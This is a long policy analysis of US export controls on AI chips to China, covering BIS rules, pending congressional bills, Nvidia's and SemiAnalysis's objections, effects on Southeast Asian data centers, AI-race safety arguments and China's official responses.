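N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and 1.69 is the error that would remain however large both became. If a developer balances N and D well, ten times the training compute removes about 30% of the error above 1.69. Better prediction does not improve skill at programming or chemistry by a predictable amount, but larger training runs have brought broad gains from one generation of models to the next. The formula also implies diminishing returns, so a rival with a tenth of the computing power would be behind but could still train capable models.

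The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first general rule on these chips, states that China was using advanced computing to improve the "speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". Officials were also concerned about its use in autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, in the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and in the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

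In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security is concerned with "advanced SI models capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The rule's examples are better weapons, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Officials' main concern had shifted since 2022 from powerful computers, for which AI was one of several uses, to the models themselves.

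Supporters of the limits say civilian and military AI are hard to separate because of "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. Older US controls on support for weapons programs generally applied only if a supplier knew about the forbidden use. In 2022 BIS argued that fusion makes such uses harder to recognize, which makes rules that depend on the supplier's knowledge less effective. It therefore required a license for sales of these chips to any buyer in China, military or not. Supporters add that China's 2017 intelligence law obliges companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services, regardless of what a company has promised its American supplier.

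The US government has not applied this reasoning consistently. It licenses H200s for China on the condition that no military user gets access, and it exempts recommender systems from the limits on renting. Someone who took military-civil fusion entirely seriously would allow neither, because both policies assume that officials and companies can tell harmless Chinese uses from dangerous ones.

When the controls began, the United States was in a strong position to limit China's supply of high-end chips. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, notes that China had no substitutes of equal quality for the high-end chips that US rules could cover. That position depends on allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment China would need to make its own chips.

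Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, concluded in a September 2022 speech that for basic technologies such as advanced chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). The United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the earlier, narrower policy as denying China technology that had a likely military use or whose transfer would impair America's ability to stay ahead in commercial fields with possible military applications. Under Sullivan's version, officials need not identify a military use, and no lead is large enough. Trump's policy of selling the H200 while withholding the newer Blackwell chips is in practice closer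 to the old sliding scale.

### Why training, and why some supporters add inference

In a 2025 policy statement warning cloud providers, the US Bureau of Industry and Security determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" weapons and military-intelligence uses in China.

There are two practical reasons to focus on training. First, a supplier can hardly overlook a customer who wants enough chips for a large training run, whereas the few chips needed to run a finished model attract little notice. Second, once a Chinese developer has downloaded a trained model's weights from a data center in Malaysia, no later export rule can take them back. The developer can copy the weights without limit and run them in China on Chinese chips.

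This reasoning was more convincing when models answered immediately. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and often do better the longer they work. Agents may work on a task for hours. Writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so a model has used about as much computing power as its training did once it has written three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B that is about 47 trillion tokens, which 100,000 copies each writing 100 tokens a second would produce in 54 days. A country could have an excellent model but too few chips to get much work out of it.

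Automated research makes inference even more important. If a developer uses thousands of copies of a model to write code and run experiments for its successor, the chips running those copies help build that successor. In July 2025, 20 former officials and policy experts, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made a similar argument against H20 sales. They pointed out that the H20 is well suited to inference, which had driven much of the recent progress in reasoning models.

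BIS has moved in the same direction with its November rule, which limits inference as well as training. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would require a license for any data-center chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, even if its processing speed is low. That would cover chips suited to inference, such as the H20. Before approving a sale, the Commerce Department would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the American advantage in total installed processing power, which includes chips for both training and inference. However, limits on inference are harder to defend as a narrow security measure because they affect many more people than limits on training do, including Chinese students and office workers who use chatbots.

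### Military advantage, commercial lead or time for safety

Supporters want a lead for different reasons. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) collects statements from the bill's sponsors. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, describes an arms race in which "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, worries that China will copy American technology and put American companies out of business. Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, mentions military modernization and jobs at home.

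Officials in the Biden administration were also concerned about human rights. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler said that technological leadership "is about values as well as innovation". The examples BIS gave in the opening of its 2026 rule do not include surveillance of citizens.

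Others want time to make advanced AI safe. They believe that very capable AI could be dangerous whoever builds it, because developers do not yet know how to control it reliably. A company with a two-year lead can delay a model for six months of testing far more easily than one whose rival is a month behind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that withholding chips from China would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. Amodei also shares the military aim, because he fears what an authoritarian government could do with such AI.

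These aims call for different rules in several cases.

| Decision | For military advantage | For a commercial lead | For time to make AI safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell Alibaba chips one generation old | Refuse if the armed forces could use them | Sell if the income outweighs the help to a competitor | Sell if they are too few or too weak for a frontier model |
| Rent ByteDance chips for video recommendations | Allow | Refuse, because recommendations earn money that pays for its AI | Allow if ByteDance cannot switch the chips to training |
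| Let Chinese companies run existing models | Refuse for military and intelligence work | Refuse if the service competes with American ones | Mostly allow, except for automated AI research |
| Make American developers test more before releasing stronger models | No | No | Yes |

The current rules fit the military and commercial aims best. The exemption for recommender systems makes sense on military grounds but helps some of America's strongest commercial rivals. The condition that H200 sales must not delay American orders protects American chip buyers more than it hinders the Chinese armed forces. The original version of the AI Overwatch Act would also require an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for winning the race with China. That would do little to gain time for safety, because American developers could use their whole lead to go faster. The safety argument works only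 if these developers slow down at some point, voluntarily or because another law requires it.

Even groups whose main concern is AI safety tend to argue in competitive terms when they address Congress. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit, recommends the Chip Security Act because it would hinder smuggling and let American companies export more chips, though more exports would probably not give anyone more time to work on safety.

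### The AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts

Banks and Warren introduced the AI Overwatch Act on April 30, 2026, with two more senators from each party. FDD Action (2026) endorsed it the same day. FDD Action is the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on China. The bill's original text divides chips into two classes and would require BIS to refuse every license for the stronger class, which includes chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, such as Blackwell. Chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, would fall into this class at a TPP of only 4,800, so Nvidia could not design a new H200-class chip for China.

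For weaker chips such as the H200, BIS would have to send Congress each license application 30 days before approving it and certify that the buyer would not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities. The original bill would also have canceled all existing licenses and suspended new ones until two weeks after Congress received the victory strategy.

The version that Senator Jim Banks attached to the Senate's annual defense bill in July was closer to Trump's existing policy. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Banks's office, reports that the ban on the strongest chips would last 18 months. The required certifications now largely covered conditions already in the January H200 rule, such as protecting the supply to American customers. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that the version under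 negotiation in December would also give Congress 30 days to block other sales of advanced chips, and that it addresses remote access to chips in overseas data centers.

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address smuggling. The bill followed reports of restricted chips reaching China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original text, reproduced on congress.wiki, gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require that every covered chip be equipped, before export, with a means of verifying its location.

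One method is to time a chip's response to a message from a trusted server. The chip responds with a digital signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a response within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers from the server. A chip in Shanghai would take at least about 25 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore, some 3,800 kilometers away. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, but the lack of a response would give the authorities a reason to investigate. The method does not prevent renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner reported it.

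The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Faisal describes the December version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which gives companies more choice than the original did. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

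Neither act was law as of December 9, 2026, but both were in a defense bill close to passage, The Business Times reported. The bill also included the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Later that day, his committee questioned Jensen Huang about smuggling. Nvidia had reinstated Huang as chief executive after an 11-day absence. In 2025, Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop Banks's earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones.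 The White House may be less willing to help this time. On November 29, Trump said he did not want China to have Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

Politicians risk little by supporting these bills. Banks said on December 5 that over 60% of Americans opposed sending the best chips to China. The survey results, reported in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), are somewhat less clear. 57% agreed that the government should strictly limit such sales, and 36% disagreed. The higher figure, 64%, is the share who wanted chip trade policy to prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage over letting American companies sell abroad.

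Much of the detailed argument comes from think tanks and former officials. In December 2022, Rasser and Wolf judged in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the Biden administration had got the scope, scale and timing of its controls right, despite some flaws. Kevin Wolf ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama.

Anthropic has argued publicly for tighter limits since at least January 2025. The limits help its business, because it competes with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and needs scarce chips. It has few Chinese customers to lose, since it has refused to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership since September 2025. Nvidia has the opposite interest. These interests are a good reason to check what each company claims about China, though they do not make either company wrong.

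### Whether military uses need frontier-scale training

The argument is weakest in linking military uses to frontier models. A drone or a radar jammer has to run its software on a small chip with little power, so its models must be small. Engineers simulate nuclear explosions and hypersonic flight on supercomputers, mostly with more precise arithmetic than AI needs, and can do so without training any AI model.

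Even language models for military use can be small. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT from a freely available Llama model with 13 billion weights, about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had already paid for the original training, and the researchers trained the model further on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. An army that needs a few thousand chips can also use Chinese ones or buy from smugglers. A limit on very large clusters therefore hinders Alibaba far more than it hinders a weapons laboratory.

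Supporters reply that the next military uses will differ because planning a campaign, analyzing intelligence and finding flaws in software all draw on general reasoning, which improves with larger training runs. Hacking is their best example. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work.

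A capable general model was clearly useful to these attackers, but they used an American one over the internet and needed no advanced chips of their own. Supporters of the limits can answer that Anthropic detected the campaign and closed the accounts, which it could not have done if the model had run on servers in China. They also argue that waiting for proof of a decisive military use is risky, because China would already have the chips by then.

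The reply is reasonable for hacking and intelligence analysis, but not for the older examples of missile design and jamming, because a limit on frontier-scale training does not target the computers used for that work.

### How long a lead has to last

Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" leaves open how long a lead must last to be worth its cost in lost sales and, according to critics, in faster Chinese chipmaking. A rough calculation shows how an advantage in computing power translates into time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing at least fourfold a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these make effective computing power grow about twelvefold a year. If both countries improve at this rate, a Chinese developer with a tenth of the computing power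 reaches the American level after

log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.93 years,

or about 11 months. This assumes that both sides know the same methods. If the limits also make China's computing power grow more slowly than America's, the delay increases every year.

An 11-month head start can be valuable to a software company, but it is worth less to an armed force, which often takes years to buy a new system and train people to use it. Supporters who care about military power therefore also argue that even if China matches the best American model within a year, it may have far fewer chips to run it on.

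Amodei gave another answer in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argued that a country might turn a temporary lead into a durable one because AI systems can help build better AI systems. If American developers automate most of their research 11 months before Chinese developers do, and their progress then becomes three times as fast, they will have made 33 months of progress at the old rate by the time the Chinese developers reach the same point. The argument holds only if the faster research does not soon run into other bottlenecks, such as the computing power needed for experiments, and if Chinese developers cannot copy the results.

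The argument that a lead compounds also conflicts with the argument that a lead gives developers time for safety. A developer that uses its 11-month lead to automate research as fast as possible is not using that time to make its models safer, and it would be moving fastest just as its systems were becoming hardest to control. Amodei's two essays are consistent only if the lead is long enough that a developer can use part of it to be cautious and still stay ahead.

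The AI Overwatch Act does not specify how long a ban would need to last to be enough. If Trump signs the defense bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban would last until about June 2028, when the first Blackwell chips will be more than three years old. The original bill would have required the Commerce Department to estimate what AI China could build with only its own chips, and whether access to American chips would lead it to make fewer of its own. That assessment would have been due after the ban began.

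## The case against the limits

Critics of the limits want different things. Nvidia argues that the United States can win the AI race by selling chips to China. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, would rather restrict chipmaking machines than the computing power Chinese companies rent. Others think the race itself is the danger and that the limits speed it up.

### Nvidia's case for selling

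Jensen Huang defended his company's position before Congress in December 2026. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the United States gains when the world builds its AI data centers on American technology. He also wrote that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. In a statement to House members on December 1, summarized in ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he accepted some limits for national security but warned that banning all sales would push China to build up its own chip industry.

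The argument that the limits help Huawei depends on software as much as on chips. Most AI developers rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for its own processors. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code, retrain its engineers and do without many ready-made tools. While Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, few have reason to switch, so Huawei has fewer customers to find faults in its products. If they all have to switch, they fix the faults together, which makes the move easier for later customers. Huawei could then offer a mature product in other countries.

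Trump administration officials have made similar arguments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim of selling older chips was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that H20 sales would deny Huawei a protected home market from which to expand abroad.

Supporters of the limits reply that China will replace American chips whatever Washington allows, because its government wants domestic suppliers. They say selling chips to China only gives its developers good ones until domestic chips catch up. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, told Huang that selling technology to China "allows them to compete with us, not the other way around". Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes selling China either powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang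 Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

A ban gives Huawei more customers, which helps most if a lack of customers is holding the company back. If it is instead short of factory capacity and memory, it can already sell every good chip it makes, and extra demand mainly raises prices and encourages investment in factories that will take years to build. The effect on software is faster, because developers with no alternative start improving Huawei's tools at once.

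Chinese dependence on US chips is also useful to the United States only if it is prepared to cut off supplies, and every cutoff gives Chinese buyers more reason to find other suppliers. A company that has lost access to several Nvidia chips since 2022 is unlikely to rely on Nvidia again without a backup, even if sales resume.

Huang's other argument is about money. On a 2025 earnings call he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", ABC News reports. In the Senate he argued that more foreign sales bring in more taxes, which "will fund more military". He also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to "practically zero" in three or four years, according to Prokerala's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first, let older compete* (2026).

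US rules explain only part of that fall. Nvidia stopped shipping chips it had licenses to sell, and Beijing has also put up barriers, as The Straits Times notes.

Losing Chinese sales probably has little effect on Nvidia's research for now. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China, or 13% of its revenue, and spent about 10% of its total revenue on research and development. If Chinese sales paid for a proportional share of that spending, they contributed about $1.7 billion. That figure overstates the loss, because Nvidia has had more orders than it can fill and can sell most of the chips elsewhere. Huang's argument would be stronger if demand in the rest of the world fell.

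### How old a chip must be before China can buy it

Huang defended a narrower position than his critics often suggest. He told Senator Jim Banks that America should have the most advanced chips "first and most", and that American companies should be free to sell older generations around the world. When Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked whether this meant selling to China, he said it was "more nuanced than that". Britt said it was "totally unacceptable" for his products to reach adversaries at all.

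Huang's position is close to the Trump administration's policy of licensing the H200 and withholding Blackwell. After the hearing, a White House spokesperson said the most advanced chips must go to American developers, "not Chinese shell companies" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). It is less clear when a chip becomes old enough to sell. Huang described earlier generations as "far inferior", but the H200 has about 44% of the B200's total processing performance. Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two, so Huang's principle, taken literally, would allow Blackwell sales to China as soon as its successor, Rubin, reached American customers. The AI Overwatch Act would block those sales for 18 months.

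Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked whether the Pentagon should decide when chips are old enough to sell abroad. Huang answered that he would comply with any policy and that there were "always trade-offs". He did not suggest a test of his own.

Banks asked why Nvidia had reportedly spent $5 million lobbying against the priority for American buyers in his GAIN AI Act. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill. Nvidia said publicly in 2025 that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill would therefore restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. If Nvidia never did deprive them, the priority would have required little of it beyond paperwork. The company apparently wanted to apply the priority itself, without a law that the Commerce Department could enforce.

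Senator Elizabeth Warren went further, alleging that Huang lied about the risks of selling to China and bought favorable treatment from the administration (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). She cited $1 million for Trump's inauguration, another $1 million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago and a $25 million pledge for the White House ballroom. Huang maintains that Nvidia complies with export law and has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. Mollman and Feldman report that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

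Whatever the investigators find, Huang's reliability does not affect the argument about dependence, but it matters to his case for licensed sales because the license conditions leave much of the checking to the exporter. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he used to insist that nobody was smuggling Nvidia chips to China and that China did not use American chips to train its weapons. On December 3 he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said it was hard to know the end users because "they're not my customers".

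Opponents of the limits lost their best-connected advocate for 11 days in November, when Huang was removed as chief executive. In that time, BIS published its rule and Nvidia stopped shipping H200-class chips to China. His absence probably did not cause the rule, which is long and must have taken more than a few days to write, but it may have made the rule easier to issue. Since his return, Huang has defended sales of older chips in principle, but Nvidia has told investors that it expects no data-center revenue from China.

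### SemiAnalysis's case for letting Chinese companies rent

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, November 12, 2026) argued that Washington should let Chinese developers rent chips outside China. SemiAnalysis, where they work, favors some restrictions and has long criticized chip smuggling. But its analysts expected Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law after Huang's resignation, and thought politicians had not considered the consequences.

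They argue first that rental gives the United States more control than a ban. When a Chinese developer uses chips in Malaysia, American authorities can in principle observe what it does and cut off its access "almost instantly", but they can do neither if it uses Huawei chips in Shanghai.

This control has been weak in practice because cloud providers generally do not monitor workloads, and because cutting off a developer's access does not recover model weights it has already downloaded.

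The November rule could supply some of the missing control. BIS reviews large rentals case by case, so it could approve them on condition that the provider reports what the customer runs and can shut it off at once. Rental would then continue under closer supervision, which is close to what SemiAnalysis recommends. If BIS refuses most applications, Chinese developers will have more reason to turn to domestic or smuggled chips. Even SemiAnalysis expects only a modest effect on their motivation, describing rental as making China "(even slightly)" less eager to use its own chips.

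Patel and colleagues also argue that Americans benefit in return, because American companies profit from the rentals and Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods. DeepSeek, for example, has released two libraries that any American company can use. DeepEP speeds up the exchange of data between chips when a model is spread over many of them, and DeepGEMM speeds up the multiplication of tables of numbers. Many American startups build their products on openly available Chinese models, so weaker Chinese models would hurt them too.

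Supporters of the limits who care about America's commercial lead would see the startups' reliance on Chinese models as part of the problem. Those who worry about China's military would add that the military can use the same published methods. Americans do benefit, but they benefit most when Chinese models are close to the frontier, which the limits are meant to prevent.

The analysts also worry about American dependence on China. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Dell all rely on Chinese suppliers, and Nvidia and AMD employ engineers in China who write low-level software for their chips. If the US government cuts off chip sales to China, it has to expect these companies' supplies and engineering work there to suffer too.

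SemiAnalysis would focus on the MATCH Act's restrictions on chipmaking equipment. China would then remain unable to make enough good chips of its own, and its developers would rent access to American chips, which Washington could cut off. The firm also favors rules like the AI Diffusion Rule, although that rule was broader than the current one. It therefore objects to the current choice of controls but would accept heavy regulation of a different kind.

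### Objections to the threshold and the paperwork

The license requirement begins with the fifth rack of GB200s. A rack costs roughly $3 million, so the requirement applies from about $15 million of hardware. That is a modest contract for the industry and far smaller than Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan. The requirement therefore covers many businesses that have nothing to do with training a frontier model.

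Supporters can answer that BIS set the threshold low because developers can split their work. A developer could easily avoid a limit of 20,000 chips per data center by signing three contracts for 10,000 each, and a cluster of 10,000 is large enough for serious training. The low threshold makes splitting much harder, but it also requires licenses for a good deal of harmless business.

Companies can still comment formally on the rule, and their criticisms of the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 suggest what many of them will write. Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, called that rule a "200+ page regulatory morass". Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, warned that it would give Chinese competitors much of the world market.

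The new rule is shorter but requires more investigation, because operators have to trace who owns their customers. Huang complained to the Senate about "extremely complex export control laws" and said chips pass from Nvidia to computer makers and then to data centers or cloud companies. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to check the identity and location of its chips, but Huang cautioned that some customers and countries may not accept it.

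Supporters point out that banks, which have millions of customers, have had to identify the people behind their accounts for decades. A data center operator that rents out hundreds of AI chips at a time has few customers, each with a large contract. It can reasonably ask who they are, although it will not always discover a well-hidden owner.

Small foreign operators have a better complaint about unequal treatment, because American competitors in the same country do not need the new country license. BIS cites the risk of diversion to justify the difference, which also gives American cloud companies an advantage, whether or not BIS intended one.

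### Costs since November 2026

The first effects appeared before BIS had decided any licenses under the rule. Nvidia has reportedly halted AI server shipments to the four listed Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that operators that signed up Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

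SemiAnalysis estimates that the rule has delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of cloud business. That total combines delays, which may cost an operator a few months' rent, with cancellations, which may leave it with an empty building. Part of the disruption could end once BIS starts to issue licenses. Nvidia's reported halt went further than the rule, which allows suppliers to apply for licenses to serve customers in all four countries.

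Malaysia has the most to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Investors and lenders are now reassessing projects that depend on Chinese demand, especially in Johor, the state next to Singapore, which has many of the data centers. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centers, and that the effects could spread to Thailand and Indonesia (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*).

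The Malaysian government has nevertheless chosen to cooperate, saying that data centers must comply with the US rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Days before the rule became public, the government also said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips.

Singapore has been careful to protect its reputation. On November 16, a government spokesperson called it a "trusted international business hub" that does not condone companies using their Singapore connection to get around other countries' laws. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) adds that officials were discussing the details with US authorities. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports fears that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom.

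Supporters of the limits say the rule is meant to cost these projects their Chinese tenants, and they expect others to use much of the capacity. AI chips are scarce, so an operator can usually resell them, and American cloud companies can keep expanding in the listed countries. But buildings, power lines and loans are harder to move than chips. Local developers and their banks, who had no part in writing the rule, will bear most of the loss if no one takes over the projects.

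The limits may also do political harm, though more slowly. American and Chinese technology companies have promised billions of dollars of investment in Southeast Asia (Wen 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes the dilemma of governments that have to choose between American and Chinese technology. If American supply depends on rules that can change in a week, some of these governments may want Chinese hardware as a backup. For now, BIS's warnings about Huawei's Ascend chips and the shortage of those chips make that difficult.

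### Racing, AI safety and Taiwan

Huang and the senators who questioned him agree that America must win the AI race. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, reject that premise. In their January 2025 essay *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race*, they argued that US controls had spurred China to develop its own technology and made cooperation harder. Both countries face dangers from advanced AI that neither can manage alone, such as terrorists misusing it or people losing control of it. Neither country will slow down to deal with these dangers if both fear losing the race.

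*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a race of this kind mathematically. In a simple version, two teams know each other's abilities, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Raising that level by one unit lowers the team's speed by one unit. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

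Suppose the leading team chooses safety s. The other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the lead. This gamble is worth taking if s − lead is greater than s × (1 − enmity), the value it places on losing. The leader can therefore discourage the gamble only by keeping its own safety at or below

s = lead ÷ enmity

with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6. If chip limits raise the lead to 0.4 but enmity to 0.8, the level falls to 0.5, and the world is less safe even though the leader is further ahead. If enmity rises only to 0.6, the level increases to about 0.67.

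The model is far too simple to predict what governments will do, but it shows what the two sides disagree about. Supporters who want time for safety count on the larger lead, while Graylin and Triolo worry about the enmity. In his opening statement at the Huang hearing, Senator Tim Scott said, "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), which gives some idea of the mood in Washington.

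The limits have not stopped the US and China from talking. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, well after the first chip controls. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump also met Xi in Shenzhen soon after the November 2026 rule appeared. But the 2024 agreement did not affect how companies train or test their models, where both countries would give up far more by promising to slow down. Supporters of the limits also argue that China has more reason to negotiate if it is behind, and that inspectors could verify an agreement on training more easily if they knew where the advanced chips were.

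TSMC makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that cutting China off from these chips means a war that destroyed TSMC's factories would hurt China less, while it would still hurt the United States enormously. He would let China depend on chips from Taiwan and instead restrict the equipment it needs to make its own.

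Supporters of the limits answer that China's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI chips, and that its leaders would decide on a war mainly for political and military reasons. They also think selling China more AI chips would strengthen the armed forces that might invade. China would still lose a great deal if TSMC's factories stopped, because they make many other kinds of chips for Chinese companies, which provided about 11% of TSMC's revenue in 2024. Thompson's argument therefore concerns only one of many influences on a decision to go to war. It would be stronger if the United States also limited the ordinary processors that China still buys from Taiwan.

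## China's protests, warnings and countermeasures

China's government objects to the limits mainly in short official statements. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which also runs China's export controls, comments on new US rules, and the Foreign Ministry answers reporters' questions at its regular briefings. Their arguments have changed little since 2022, but China's actions have varied more. It has restricted mineral exports, opened cases against American chip companies and even kept its own companies from buying chips that the US had approved for sale to them.

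### The arguments

China's most frequent complaint is that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back competitors. On November 17, 2026, the day after the Commerce Department released its remote access rule, a MOFCOM spokesperson accused the US of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction". This is China's usual term for applying American law to what people do in other countries, such as a Malaysian company renting out chips in Malaysia.

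China has some grounds for this complaint. The rule covers large rentals to any Chinese company, even for a shopping chatbot, and some American senators defend chip limits partly as protection for American businesses. But Chinese officials rarely address the US argument that China's armed forces can use what its private companies develop, and they do not say what chip control they would accept as a genuine security measure.

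On November 12, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several H200s despite the controls. The university does military research and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. Mao said she was not aware of the case but objected to "discriminatory lists of various kinds", as Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) reported.

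MOFCOM also argues that the November rule departs from the consensus between Trump and Xi. This is hard to check, because no published part of their trade truce bars new limits on AI chips. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit*, describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology limits and China keeps supplying critical minerals to the United States. If the leaders did agree to this, China has good reason to complain about the rule. US officials, in turn, complain that shipments of rare-earth magnets arrive too slowly.

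China also argues that US controls disrupt supply chains. After BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses for advanced chips, MOFCOM spokesperson He Yongqian said that US controls had seriously undermined the stability of the global semiconductor industry (Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026)). In July, when three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment were about to be added to the Senate's defense bill, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and said this "serves no one's interest" (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The canceled and delayed orders in Southeast Asia support this argument, but China has also disrupted supply chains with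 its limits on rare-earth magnets, which stopped production at several car factories in 2025.

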